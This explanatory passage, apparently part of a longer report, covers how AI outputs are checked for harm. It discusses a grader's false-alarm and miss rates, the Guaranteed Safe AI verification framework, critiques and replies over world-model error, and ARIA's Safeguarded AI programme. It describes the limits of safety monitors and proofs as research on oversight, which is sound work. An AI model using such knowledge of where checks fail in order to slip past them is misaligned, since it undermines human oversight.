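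False alarms cause the opposite error. If the true harm rate is 1 in 10,000 and the grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, it will flag about 100 of 10,000 answers, of which about one is harmful. The upper limit on the flagged share is about 1.2%, more than a hundred times the true harm rate. Human reviewers can fix this with fairly little work by checking the 100 flagged answers. Finding harmful answers that the grader missed takes much more work, because they could be anywhere among the other 9,900.

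### Guarantees about effects in the world

Some researchers want to prove limits on the harm itself. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For ACAS Xu, the world model would have to cover how aircraft move, how quickly pilots respond and how inaccurate the sensors can be. The specification could require the aircraft to stay a certain distance apart.

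Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols and cannot provide the same certainty about the physical world. Many of the most serious threats, such as an engineered pathogen, involve systems too complex to model in enough detail, and nobody can measure their starting conditions accurately enough. Someone would also have to inspect the real equipment to confirm that the proof applies to it.

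Dalrymple and colleagues define the guarantee relative to the world model, so they do not claim certainty about the physical world. Nora Ammann argues in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a useful guarantee does not need a complete model of the world, and that the approach can start with particular applications. A world model can also be deliberately pessimistic, for example by allowing any wind speed up to a safe maximum instead of predicting the wind. If observations contradict the model during operation, the system can switch to a simpler controller that engineers already trust.

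Much of the disagreement is about the last term in this inequality:

$$P(\text{harm}) \le P(\text{harm and the world model is right}) + P(\text{the world model is wrong}).$$

Suppose a proof limits the first term to 1 in a million per year, but the second term, the chance that the world model leaves out an important way for things to go wrong, is 1%. The bound on the total risk is then about 1%, and a better proof would hardly lower it. For an electricity grid, engineers know the physics and have decades of operating records, so they could make the second term small. For an AI system that talks to millions of people, a world model would have to predict how those people respond, which makes Dickson's objections much stronger.

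The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the main attempt to put the framework into practice, the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. Through 2025, the programme had published mostly theory and tools for writing world models and checking proofs, rather than a guarantee for an AI system in everyday use, so it had not shown that the approach works even for a narrow application such as managing a power grid.

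Finding proofs may stop being the main obstacle, since AI tools can already help write them, as they did for Murray. AI can probably help write world models and specifications too, but people still have to judge whether these leave out an important way the system could cause harm. Murray had to judge definitions and theorem statements in the same way for a much smaller problem, certifying image classifiers.
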